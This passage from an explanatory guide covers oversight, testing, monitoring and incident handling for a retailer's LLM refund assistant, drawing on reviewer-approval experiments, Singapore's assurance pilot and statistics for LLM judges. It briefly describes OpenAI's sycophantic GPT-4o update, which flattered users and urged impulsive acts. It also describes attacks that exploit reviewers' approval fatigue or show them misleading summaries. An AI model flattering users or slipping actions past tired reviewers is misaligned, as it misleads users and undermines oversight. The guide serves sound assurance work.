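Violations like these become harder to notice when different agents take the steps. Suppose the retailer adds an agent that sends vouchers to unhappy customers. The refund assistant pays $80 for the grinder, and the new agent reads the same complaint and sends an $80 voucher. Each stays within its own cap, but together they give away twice what the retailer intended. A shared limit for each order would prevent this if both refunds and vouchers were checked against it.

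Agents can also trigger each other in a loop. A marketplace seller's agent might contest every refund, while the refund assistant reopens every contested case. The two could exchange hundreds of messages overnight without breaking any rule that applies to individual messages. A limit on how often a case can reopen would end the loop and send the dispute to a person.

Adding agents also adds work for the people who supervise them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than people can review their work, and warns that this can begin long before a visible failure. An employee who receives 100 approval requests a day from each of five agents has less than a minute per request in an eight-hour day.

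Researchers seem to have paid less attention to coordination between agents than to how a single agent works. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, found that 35% of the sources it reviewed covered coordination, compared with 85% for reasoning and planning.

### How well people review an agent's work

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions may do little to prevent errors. People tend to trust automated output too readily, which researchers call automation bias. Repeated approval requests also wear down their attention, and over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work.

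The largest experiment here is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, which asked them to approve its commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

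Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught only six that the automated check missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product that did better, and it does not report how many safe commands the automated check wrongly blocked in the experiment. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose company could lose its data. The rate may have fallen from 17% to 5% partly because people who approve quickly get through more requests and so were more likely to reach 50. Still, even 17% is far too low for a company to rely on this kind of approval as its main protection.

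How readily people approve a request seems to depend on its type. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of the coding agent's requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Plans come up less often and give the user something to disagree with. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate does not prove that they find more errors in plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

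Better displays may not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants worked with the agent on three tasks and often missed errors. Ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. One participant believed a log that listed three items as added to a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two.

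The researchers then tried different ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process, and those who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent had taken reasonable steps. The final design instead listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the old display. The study had only 12 participants and could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy, but it gives the retailer no reason to assume that a clearer screen will make its reviewers more accurate.

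Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The result will vary with the task. For example, a refund reviewer who can see a photo of the damage may have information that the model lacks.

Attackers can also exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. For example, a fraudster might send hundreds of small, valid-looking claims before a false one for $450.

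### Reviewing every refund decision or only some

If the retailer asked staff to approve all 10,000 of the assistant's monthly refund decisions, at one minute each, the work would take 167 hours a month, slightly more than one full-time job. Without review, 200 wrong decisions would cost $16,000. If the reviewers caught 70% of them, 60 would remain, costing $4,800.

Alternatively, staff could review only the decisions that carry a warning sign. In the earlier example of handing cases to staff, there are 800 of these, and they include 100 of the 200 wrong decisions. With three minutes for each decision, reviewers might catch 90 of those 100. The table uses a cost of $30 an hour for staff time.

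| | No review | All 10,000 decisions | 800 selected decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 0 hours | 167 hours | 40 hours |
| Staff cost | $0 | $5,000 | $1,200 |
| Wrong decisions remaining | 200 | 60 | 110 |
| Cost of those decisions | $16,000 | $4,800 | $8,800 |
| Total cost | $16,000 | $9,800 | $10,000 |

The two kinds of review cost almost the same in total, but reviewing everything depends on people staying alert through 10,000 decisions, 98% of which are correct. If reviewers catch less than about 69% of the errors, reviewing only the selected cases costs less. If they catch only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, they prevent about $2,200 of errors at a cost of $5,000.

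Reviewers also overturn some correct decisions. If they overturn 1% of these, reviewing everything creates 98 new errors, which cost $7,840. The total cost rises to $17,640, more than the cost of no review. Reviewing only the selected cases creates seven new errors at the same rate and raises the total to $10,560.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a more general argument for asking reviewers to approve only some actions. It argues that a guardrail that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The best number of requests depends on how quickly the particular reviewer tires.

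As with handovers, selection is worthwhile only if the warning signs identify problems better than chance. The retailer can check this by also reviewing a random sample of the other 9,200. Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* similarly send experts low-confidence outputs along with a random sample of the rest.

Reviewers also need to see refusals. Of the 200 wrong decisions broken down earlier, 150 were refusals of valid claims and 50 were wrong payments. If the approval step were attached to the payment tool, reviewers would never see the 150 wrong refusals, because refusing a refund does not use the tool. The step would protect the retailer's money but would not help most of the harmed customers.

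*VITAL* treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other. The retailer could mix 100 decisions that it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' normal work over several weeks, with the code set to block any payment that would result from approving one. If reviewers caught 70 of them, their true catch rate would probably be between 61% and 79%. That range is too wide to settle which kind of review is cheaper, but it would show whether the reviewers did much better than Anthropic's testers.

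## Testing before release

Measuring how many wrong decisions the reviewers catch tests only one safeguard. Before the retailer opens the refund assistant to customers, it must also test whether the whole application (model, documents, filters, tools and reviewers working together) stays within the limits on its risk list.

### From the risk list to a decision

In its voluntary guidelines, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises companies to set a pass mark for each risk before testing. Some pass marks are absolute, such as no failures on a set of known prompts for illegal content. Others come from a comparison, for example with the staff who used to do the job. The retailer can use its existing limit of one wrong refusal in 50 valid claims, and allow no disclosure of another customer's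 address.

The testers then write cases for each risk. A case for wrong refusals needs a customer's messages, an invented order, the policy in force at the time and the decision that the policy requires. The coffee grinder might arrive 30 days before the claim in one case and 31 days before it in another. Other cases might cover clearance items, gifts and customers who write in Spanish. IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one, with a larger number of unusual cases where the stakes are high.

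The testers run every case through the finished application and check the intermediate steps, such as which policy passage the search found and what the model wrote on the refund form. A correct decision can hide a fault, such as when the assistant refunds the grinder after reading last year's policy. To learn what one part contributes, testers can test it alone, or switch it off and rerun the cases. If switching off a filter changes no results, the retailer may be paying for a filter that only adds delay and false alarms.

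Ordinary code can grade the refund amount and the final order record. An LLM judge can check whether a reply misstates the customer's rights, and a person can settle the doubtful cases.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 cases fail. The testers read them and find that the search returned an old policy in 18, the model miscounted the days in 7, and the expected answer was wrong in 5. The retailer can remove the old policy, count the days in code and correct the expected answers. It should then rerun all 1,000 cases, because a change that fixes one failure can cause another. It should also keep a few hundred cases hidden from the engineers, who may otherwise tune the assistant to the test without improving it for customers.

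Finally, the retailer records which version it tested, what failed, which failures it accepted and who approved the release. IMDA allows a company to change a pass mark after testing if it has evidence and documents the reason. This is sensible when a new safeguard has made a failure harmless, but a manager facing a launch deadline can usually find a reason to change the mark, so someone outside the project should approve any change.

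### Where test cases come from

| Source of cases | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark: ready-made tasks with answers or grading rules | Common harms, and how the application compares with others | Errors about the retailer's own policy |
| Company-specific cases | Wrong decisions under the actual policy | Situations that nobody thought of |
| Simulated users: an LLM plays the customer | Failures that develop over several messages | Behaviour that the LLM does not imitate |
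| Red-teaming | The worst failures that a determined person can cause | How often failures occur in ordinary use |

Benchmarks can contain serious mistakes. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten benchmarks for agents that found flawed tasks in seven. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one of them. The retailer can check its own test cases by scoring a dummy assistant that refuses every claim. If the dummy passes 40% of the cases, the real assistant's score of 70% is much less impressive.

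A simulated customer can respond when the assistant asks an unexpected question, which a recorded conversation can't do. But the simulation can also change the task. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta tries to prevent this. When Meta replays a real conversation, the simulated customer must make all of the original customer's requests and no others, and it may answer the assistant's questions only from facts it has been given. If the simulated customer invented a receipt for the grinder, the assistant might approve a claim that it should have questioned.

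Even carefully simulated customers differ from real ones. Caban cites an experiment in which agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which LLM played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

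Red-teamers look for failures on purpose, so the share of their attempts that succeed is a poor guide to how often the application will fail in ordinary use. If they extract an address in three of 500 attempts, the retailer has three faults to fix, but it cannot conclude that 0.6% of customers will see somebody else's address.

### What 17 organisations chose to test

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, the earlier example of 17 deployers working with 16 testing firms, ran from February to May 2025. The applications described in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) included an airport chatbot, a coding assistant and a tool that screens job candidates. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live for at least some users, so most of the testing came after release.

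Deployers named accuracy among their three main concerns for 15 applications, and use-specific rules and harmful content for nine each. They named security and inappropriate disclosure of data for only three each. This may be partly because twelve of the applications served only staff, although the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows that attackers can also reach an internal tool.

The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except for general risks such as harmful content. Public benchmarks don't contain a bank's internal rules or a hospital's patient reports, so they can't show whether an application handles these correctly. Most testers therefore used cases specific to the application, but 13 of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable ones. Most ran a few hundred cases, and many spent 50–100 hours on the work over two to four weeks.

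AI Verify Foundation drew four recommendations from the pilot:

- Test what matters for the particular use. Changi Airport, for example, measured how often its chatbot refused questions that it should have answered.
- Don't expect suitable test data to exist already. Budget for people and software to create realistic, unusual and hostile cases.
- Look inside the application as well as at its final output.
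- Use LLM judges, but design them carefully and check them against people.

The organisers did not ask to see the test results. The pilot is therefore good evidence of how companies test and what they find difficult, but it can't show how safe the 17 applications were or whether following the recommendations makes an application safer.

### A hospital's report summaries

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, built an application that summarises reports from bowel examinations and tissue tests. It also recommends follow-up for each patient, based on US medical guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) names accuracy, clinical safety and agreement with those guidelines as the risks to test.

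The testers began with the final output, comparing each summary and recommendation with what a medical specialist considered correct. They used an LLM to score the summaries' quality. Such a score can mislead if it gives every fact equal weight. A summary might include nine facts out of ten and score well, but a doctor may not be able to rely on it if the missing fact is the number of polyps.

The consulting firm SoftServe added two checks on the intermediate steps. The first compared the facts the model had extracted with the specialist's list. The second ran those facts through the guideline's decision tree, a fixed series of questions that leads to one recommendation, and compared the result with the correct recommendation. Both checks used ordinary code, so they did not depend on another LLM's judgement.

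The extra checks help locate an error. If the model reads four polyps as two, the list of facts will be wrong. If the facts are right but the final recommendation differs from the decision tree's, the application misapplied the guideline. The checks can also expose a recommendation that is correct only by luck, because the model misread the number of polyps but the guideline recommends the same follow-up for both numbers. The refund assistant can be tested in the same way, because the model fills in a form and ordinary code applies the policy.

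Testing the steps between an application's input and its final answer takes more work. At one hospital, people had to add correct answers to past records before testers could use them for automated tests. But without access to the intermediate steps, testers may not be able to explain what went wrong. AI Verify Foundation (2025) reports that the firm Verify AI found it difficult to trace the causes of a chatbot's hallucinations without seeing what the search had retrieved.

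### The sandbox and the starter kit

The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Each project lasts up to three months, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by mid-2026. One was a retail chatbot that answers only from approved company FAQs. Another was an internal insurance assistant that the testers questioned in English, Thai, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters. *Jingjai*, the case study of that assistant, lists data leakage and hostile prompts among the risks tested.

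The sandbox does not certify applications. Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), participants publish their methods and difficulties, but only the deployer and the tester see the results. A retailer that wants to buy the tested FAQ chatbot can find out how it was tested, but would have to ask the supplier for the results.

IMDA turned the pilot's lessons into a starter kit, a procedure that others can follow. The draft covered four risks, which AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists as hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. The January 2026 version adds bias in decisions and recommends benchmarks for a few common situations. It leaves most testing of agents to future versions, so the retailer can use it to test what the assistant tells customers but needs further tests for payments.

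Pilot participants had also asked for an official way to recognise competent testers, and in May 2026 Singapore announced an accreditation programme for testing firms. Accreditation could help the retailer choose a tester, but it would not show whether the refund assistant had passed its tests.

### How LLM judges make mistakes

Most of the pilot's testers used LLMs as judges, because people are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of replies. IMDA warns that a judge may favour longer answers, give different verdicts on the same reply, or miss the same nuances as the model it is grading. The accounting firm PwC, which tested two of the applications, adds that a judge may be biased if it uses the same model as the application, although PwC had not seen this in its own assessments.

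A judge's errors can also distort the failure rate that it reports. Suppose the refund assistant breaks a rule in 2% of conversations. The judge has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. In 10,000 conversations, it catches 160 of the 200 violations and wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800, so it reports 650 violations, or 6.5%:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

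0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.065

If the retailer knows the judge's recall and false positive rate, it can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

(0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02

The correction is only as accurate as those two figures. If the retailer measures the false positive rate on 500 acceptable conversations and gets 5%, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 3% to 7%, so the corrected violation rate could be anywhere from zero to 4.5%. When violations are this rare, it is better to have a person read the 650 flagged conversations. That person should find the 160 real violations, and dividing by the recall of 0.80 gives an estimated total of 200 violations. This estimate still depends on the recall but not on the false positive rate.

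A weak judge also makes improvement look smaller than it is. If the retailer halves the true violation rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 6.5% to 5.75%. Luo and Gao call the difference between recall and false positive rate the "net detection rate". It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad conversations equally often. Here it is 0.75, so the reported rate falls by 0.75 percentage points when the true rate falls by one.

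Meta had used a group of LLM judges for more than a year before it first compared their verdicts on live conversations with those of independent human auditors. The judges' net detection rate for failures caused by the agent was −0.022, no better than chance, although the usual measures for each judge individually had looked acceptable. After repeated corrections, the rate reached 0.550.

### Agreement with people

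The simplest way to check a judge is to count how often it agrees with a person, but this can favour a useless judge. If 2% of conversations contain violations, a judge that never flags anything agrees with an accurate reviewer 98% of the time. The judge in the example above catches most of the violations but agrees only 94.7% of the time.

Researchers therefore use statistics that correct for chance. One of these, Cohen's kappa, compares two graders:

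kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that never flags anything scores 0, while the more useful judge scores about 0.36. Caban cites a comparison in which two people grading the same outputs agreed with a kappa of 0.835. Agreement with people was 0.567 for a single LLM judge and 0.432 for a panel of three LLMs, so adding judges does not necessarily help.

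Many researchers do not report such a statistic. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found none in 26 of them (47%). Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so this share is not an estimate for the whole field. A few of the papers also involved no grading. Caban and three LLMs coded the papers. They largely agreed on which papers reported a statistic, but much less on whether the reported statistics were suitable. For some questions, 8–10% of the quotations that the LLMs gave as evidence did not appear in the papers.

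An LLM judge and a human reviewer may grade conversations better together than either does alone. Luo and Gao compared three ways of deciding whether an agent at Meta had completed the customer's task. In the combined method, the judge and a reviewer graded each conversation separately. If they disagreed, a more skilled reviewer saw both verdicts and the judge's reasoning, then decided.

| Who graded | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
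|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge alone | 75.6% | 66.7% | 53.8% |
| Human alone | 67.9% | 51.3% | 73.1% |
| Judge and human together | 82.1% | 71.4% | 76.9% |

Recall here is the share of completed tasks that the graders marked as completed. The published figures imply that the agent completed about a third of the tasks, so a grader who answered "not completed" every time would have been about 67% accurate, almost the same as the human reviewers.

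The combined method was also more accurate on a second agent, at 81.7% against 75.0% for either method alone. But the researchers had no confidence intervals for these differences. The figures for the first agent are consistent with a sample of about 78 conversations, which would mean the combined method was right about only five more conversations than the judge alone. Some of the gain may also come from the extra reviewer who settles disagreements. The results give the retailer good reason to try the combined method on its own conversations, but not to expect the same improvement.

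### What passing a test proves

Suppose the assistant passes all its tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence

| Tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 10,000 conversations at that rate |
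|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 600 |
| 150 | 2% | 200 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 60,000 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |

A few hundred tests without a failure, about as many as most of the pilot's testers ran, are therefore enough to support a limit of one or two wrong refusals in 100. A limit of one address disclosure in 20,000 conversations requires about 60,000 such tests, as many conversations as the retailer has in six months.

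Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. IMDA's published guidance repeats an incorrect figure of about 10,000 from the pilot report. At that failure rate, 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of producing even one failure.

A retailer that demands no failures can also end up rejecting a good application. An assistant that wrongly refuses only 1% of valid claims, half the retailer's limit, has just a 22% chance of getting through 150 tests without a failure. With 1,000 tests, the retailer can allow up to 12 wrong refusals and still be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%. The same assistant would then pass about 79% of the time.

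This calculation holds only if the graders notice every failure. If they catch only 80%, the retailer needs 75,000 tests without a detected failure to support the limit of 1 in 20,000. An LLM judge with a false positive rate of 5% would raise about 3,750 false alarms in those tests. For disclosures, the retailer can avoid most of these grading errors by putting distinctive invented addresses in the test accounts and using ordinary code to search the replies for them.

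The tests must also be independent. Rewording each of 200 questions 300 times gives 60,000 prompts, but an assistant that handles one version of a question safely will probably handle most of the others safely too. This repetition helps measure consistency but adds little evidence about situations missing from the original 200.

### Why test cases differ from customers

Even 60,000 independent tests would support an upper limit on the failure rate in real conversations only if they were a random sample of what customers will send. Testers deliberately include difficult cases, which can make the assistant look worse than it is. Suppose half the test cases are ordinary, with a failure rate of 1%, and half are difficult, with a failure rate of 11%. The failure rate across all the tests is 6%. If only 5% of real conversations are difficult, the rate for customers would be about 1.5%.

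The retailer can make this adjustment only for the kinds of conversation it knew to include in the test, which would leave out questions about a product recall next spring, for example. Customers' past conversations with staff provide more realistic test cases, but people may write differently to a machine. Some will try to fool it, and others will leave out details they would have told a person.

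### Releasing in stages

The best way to test an assistant on real customers is to start with a small share of them. After its own tests and a trial run without payments, the retailer could send 5% of conversations, chosen at random, to the assistant and the rest to staff. If the assistant made wrong decisions in 10% of conversations instead of the expected 2%, there would be about 50 errors in the first month, costing $4,000, compared with 1,000 errors costing $80,000 after a full release.

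The retailer should choose these customers at random, because volunteers might be mostly confident people with simple claims. It should also decide beforehand what results the assistant must achieve before it handles more conversations. Staff could check all 500 decisions in the first month, which would take 25 hours at three minutes each and cost $750. If 400 of the customers had valid claims, three or fewer wrong refusals would support the conclusion that the assistant stays within the limit of one in 50. The retailer could then use the assistant for 25% of conversations and later for all of them.

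Singapore's government and Google ran a separate sandbox for AI agents. In *AI Agents*, the country's Cyber Security Agency also favours controlled testing followed by gradual real-world use. But a small release would probably not reveal a harm as rare as one address disclosure in 20,000 conversations. Customers in the early stages may also face errors that the tests missed, so they need an easy way to reach a person.

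### Writing down the argument for release

For harms too rare to measure, the retailer has to combine tests with other evidence. It can do this in a safety case, the written argument introduced earlier, by linking each claim about the application to the evidence for it. Part of the refund assistant's argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| It wrongly refuses at most one valid claim in 50 | Nine wrong refusals in 1,000 test claims, and three in the first 400 real ones | A common type of claim missing from both |
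| It does not show customers other people's addresses | The code never gives the model the address field, and 3,000 tests with invented addresses found none in a reply | An address that someone typed into an order's delivery notes |
| It does not refund an item twice | The payment system allows one refund per item, and repeated requests and network faults produced no second payment | Staff issuing a refund through another system |

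The 3,000 tests for addresses could not by themselves support a limit of 1 in 20,000. They mainly check that the code does what its designers intended, and the argument depends on that design. A reviewer can use the last column to decide where to look next. If delivery notes can contain addresses, the retailer can stop giving the notes to the model before relying on the claim.

Someone who did not build the assistant should look for gaps in the argument, since the people who wrote it may want the release to go ahead. The reviewer might notice that only 40 of the 1,000 test claims were in Spanish. Even if the assistant got all 40 right, it could still wrongly refuse about 7% of valid claims in Spanish. The retailer could then release the assistant in English and keep sending Spanish-speaking customers to staff until it has tested more Spanish claims.

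## Monitoring, model changes and incidents after release

Once the refund assistant opens to English-speaking customers, its test results start to go out of date. Customers ask about products that did not exist during testing, staff rewrite the policy and the supplier changes the model. The retailer has to keep checking the assistant in use, but there is little agreement on how to do this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST and based on three workshops and 87 papers, found that companies lack trusted standards for what to monitor.

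### What to record

To explain a disputed refusal months later, the retailer needs more than the text of the chat.

| Record | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Customer's messages and photos | Whether the customer mentioned the cracked lid |
| Retrieved passages | Whether the search found the current policy |
| Tool calls and results | Whether the order lookup returned the right delivery date |
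| Versions of the model, system prompt, policy and code | Which other customers dealt with the same faulty set-up |
| Guardrail decisions | Whether a filter replaced the assistant's reply |
| Outcome | Whether the retailer paid, and whether staff later reversed the decision |

These records often sit in separate systems, so the retailer should put the same conversation number on all of them. In a survey of 202 technology and security leaders, just over 46% said they could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*).

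Recording all this can expose private information. A photo of a cracked lid may show a child in the background, and a customer may mention an illness to explain a late claim. Masking names helps, but Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of activity can still identify someone. The retailer could delete photos and customers' messages after six months unless there is a dispute, and keep the assistant's replies, the policy version and the outcome for two years. It would then still have a record of what the assistant had told a customer who, like Moffatt, was pursuing a claim 15 months later.

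### Signs of trouble

Complaints are an obvious but weak signal. Participants in the NIST workshops said that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Reversed decisions are more informative. If staff usually overturn 10 of every 100 refusals that customers appeal and the figure rises to 30, something has probably changed.

A rise in escalations, cases the assistant passes to staff, may mean the document search is failing. A sudden fall can be worse, because the assistant may have started answering questions it used to decline. Unusual spending can be a sign of duplicate refunds or an agent stuck in a loop. The retailer should also watch for changes in what customers ask, such as a surge in messages after a product recall.

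Alert thresholds need to allow for chance variation. If the assistant passes 8% of conversations to staff, that is about 27 on an average day, and the daily number will usually vary between 17 and 36 by chance alone. An alert set at 30 would go off by chance on more than one day in four, while one set at 45 would almost never do so.

### Choosing conversations to review

None of these signals shows directly whether a decision was right, so people also have to read some conversations. At three minutes each, staff can review 200 of the month's 10,000 in ten hours, for $300. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 conversations, the chance that a random sample of 200 contains it is:

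1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The retailer would need to review about 3,000 conversations, at a cost of $4,500, to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. If it keeps reviewing 200 a month, it has a 91% chance of seeing the fault within a year, but by the end of that year the fault will have affected about 120 customers.

Staff can instead sample by risk, choosing conversations with a warning sign such as a complaint, a large refund or a poor match in the document search. Suppose 2,000 conversations have such a sign, and the fault is four times as common among them, at one in 250. The retailer could also have an LLM judge screen every conversation. The judge would flag about eight of the ten faulty conversations and 500 others, given the 80% recall and 5% false positive rate used earlier.

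| Method | Conversations staff read | Staff cost | Chance of finding the fault in a month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 200 | $300 | 18% | Misses rare faults |
| Sample by risk | 200 | $300 | 55% | Misses faults that have no warning sign |
| Automatic screening | About 510 | About $760 | Over 99% | Finds only what the judge looks for |

Random sampling remains useful because it gives an unbiased, though rough, estimate of the overall error rate. If reviewers find four wrong decisions in 200, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%.

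The retailer can combine the methods. Ordinary code can check every payment for duplicates and wrong amounts with few false alarms. Staff can then read 150 conversations chosen by risk and 50 chosen at random. Choosing those 50 at random lowers the chance of finding the fault from 55% to 48%, but gives staff some chance of noticing a problem nobody anticipated.

### Why a better model can break an application

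Engineers usually adjust a system prompt until one model behaves as they want. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that a newer model may follow the same instructions more strictly or interpret an ambiguous phrase differently. Told to request a photo when the damage is unclear, the old model might ask one customer in ten and the new one nearly everyone. A new model can also break the surrounding code, for example by writing "12 March" on the refund form where the code expects "2026-03-12".

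An improved average score can hide such failures. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the questions became reliably worse.

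The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score on that test by 3.9 points. Almost all of the drop disappeared when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A person might not notice those differences, but the code that reads the refund form could reject them. The researchers chose tests on which the models were inconsistent, so the retailer's simple cases should change less often.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

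On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem. One was training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

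OpenAI completed the release on Friday and could see the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This evidence is about ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not report that the update broke another company's application. But a refund assistant built on an equally agreeable model might promise an angry customer an exception the policy does not allow, so the retailer's tests should include customers who insist on one.

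### Controlling an update

The retailer can start by choosing a fixed version of the model instead of a name that always points to the newest one. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) warns that suppliers also update hosted models without changing the version name, so choosing a fixed version may not prevent every change. The retailer can also run a few dozen test cases every day to check for unexpected changes.

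Before moving to a new model version, the retailer should run regression tests, which check that things that used to work still do. Suppose the old model passes 970 of the retailer's 1,000 cases and the new one passes 975. The new model may have fixed 25 cases and broken 20 others, perhaps all gift orders, so the retailer has to compare the results case by case. It also needs to run each case several times. Xu and Wu cite a study of smaller models in which comparing single runs missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed.

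If test cases fail, engineers can rewrite the instructions for those tasks and rerun the tests until they pass. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that with a similar procedure, one company, Tursio, changed models in a couple of weeks instead of a couple of months.

In parallel running, both versions process the same real conversations, but only the old one can reply or pay. Over two weeks, the retailer would compare about 4,600 conversations. If the two versions made different decisions in 3% of them, staff could read all 140 or so in seven hours. The comparison becomes less reliable once the new version asks a question the old one didn't, because the customer never sees that question.

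Finally, the retailer needs a way to roll back to the old version. It should store the old model's name, system prompt and code together, because instructions rewritten for the new model may not suit the old one. Rolling back does not recover money the assistant has already paid out, so the retailer needs a separate procedure for that.

### When a supplier retires a model

All requests to a fixed version fail once the supplier shuts it down. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days, but preview versions from OpenAI or Google may get only two weeks. A company can avoid these deadlines by running an open-weight model on its own servers, but it then has to maintain the servers.

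Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced retired models, and estimates that 82% came after the shutdown date. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Two reviewers examined a sample, and among the genuine replacements made after shutdown, 40% repaired a live application and 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure, so the 82% should not be read as the share of applications that broke. The study covers only public code, and companies with paying customers may react faster.

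Longer notice seems to reduce late replacements. For an OpenAI service with a year's notice, 13% of replacements were late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60–114 days. But replacing the OpenAI service required more rewriting than changing a model name, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead. For one OpenAI preview model, 97% of replacements were late despite six months' notice.

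About 8% of the genuine replacements in the sample followed a failure that the application had hidden. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The refund assistant could similarly hide a failure if its code treated a missing model response as a refusal. The code should raise an alarm and send the customer to staff instead.

The retailer should put one person in charge of tracking shutdown dates. With 60 days' notice, two weeks of changes and two weeks of parallel running would leave about a month for a gradual release.

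### Handling an incident

Suppose an alert shows that staff are reversing three times as many refusals as usual. They find that someone uploaded a draft policy nine days ago, and the search has been returning it for some claims about damaged goods.

The retailer should stop the harm before it investigates further, by sending all damaged-goods claims to staff. It can then remove the draft, but this corrects only future decisions. To find the earlier decisions it affected, staff search the logs for conversations that retrieved the draft, and find 240 among the roughly 3,000 from those nine days. Reviewing them takes 12 hours and uncovers 90 wrongly refused claims, worth $7,200 in total. Without a record of the retrieved passages, staff would have to spend 150 hours rereading all 3,000 conversations.

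The retailer should pay the 90 customers and explain the mistake without waiting for them to complain. Some may have already bought a replacement grinder, so the message should also tell them how to reach a person about further losses. Afterwards, the retailer can add the case to its regression tests and keep drafts out of the search.

A disclosed address is more urgent. The retailer should immediately warn the person who lives there, even if it does not yet know the cause. Privacy laws may also require it to notify a regulator within days, so it should find out the deadlines before releasing the application.

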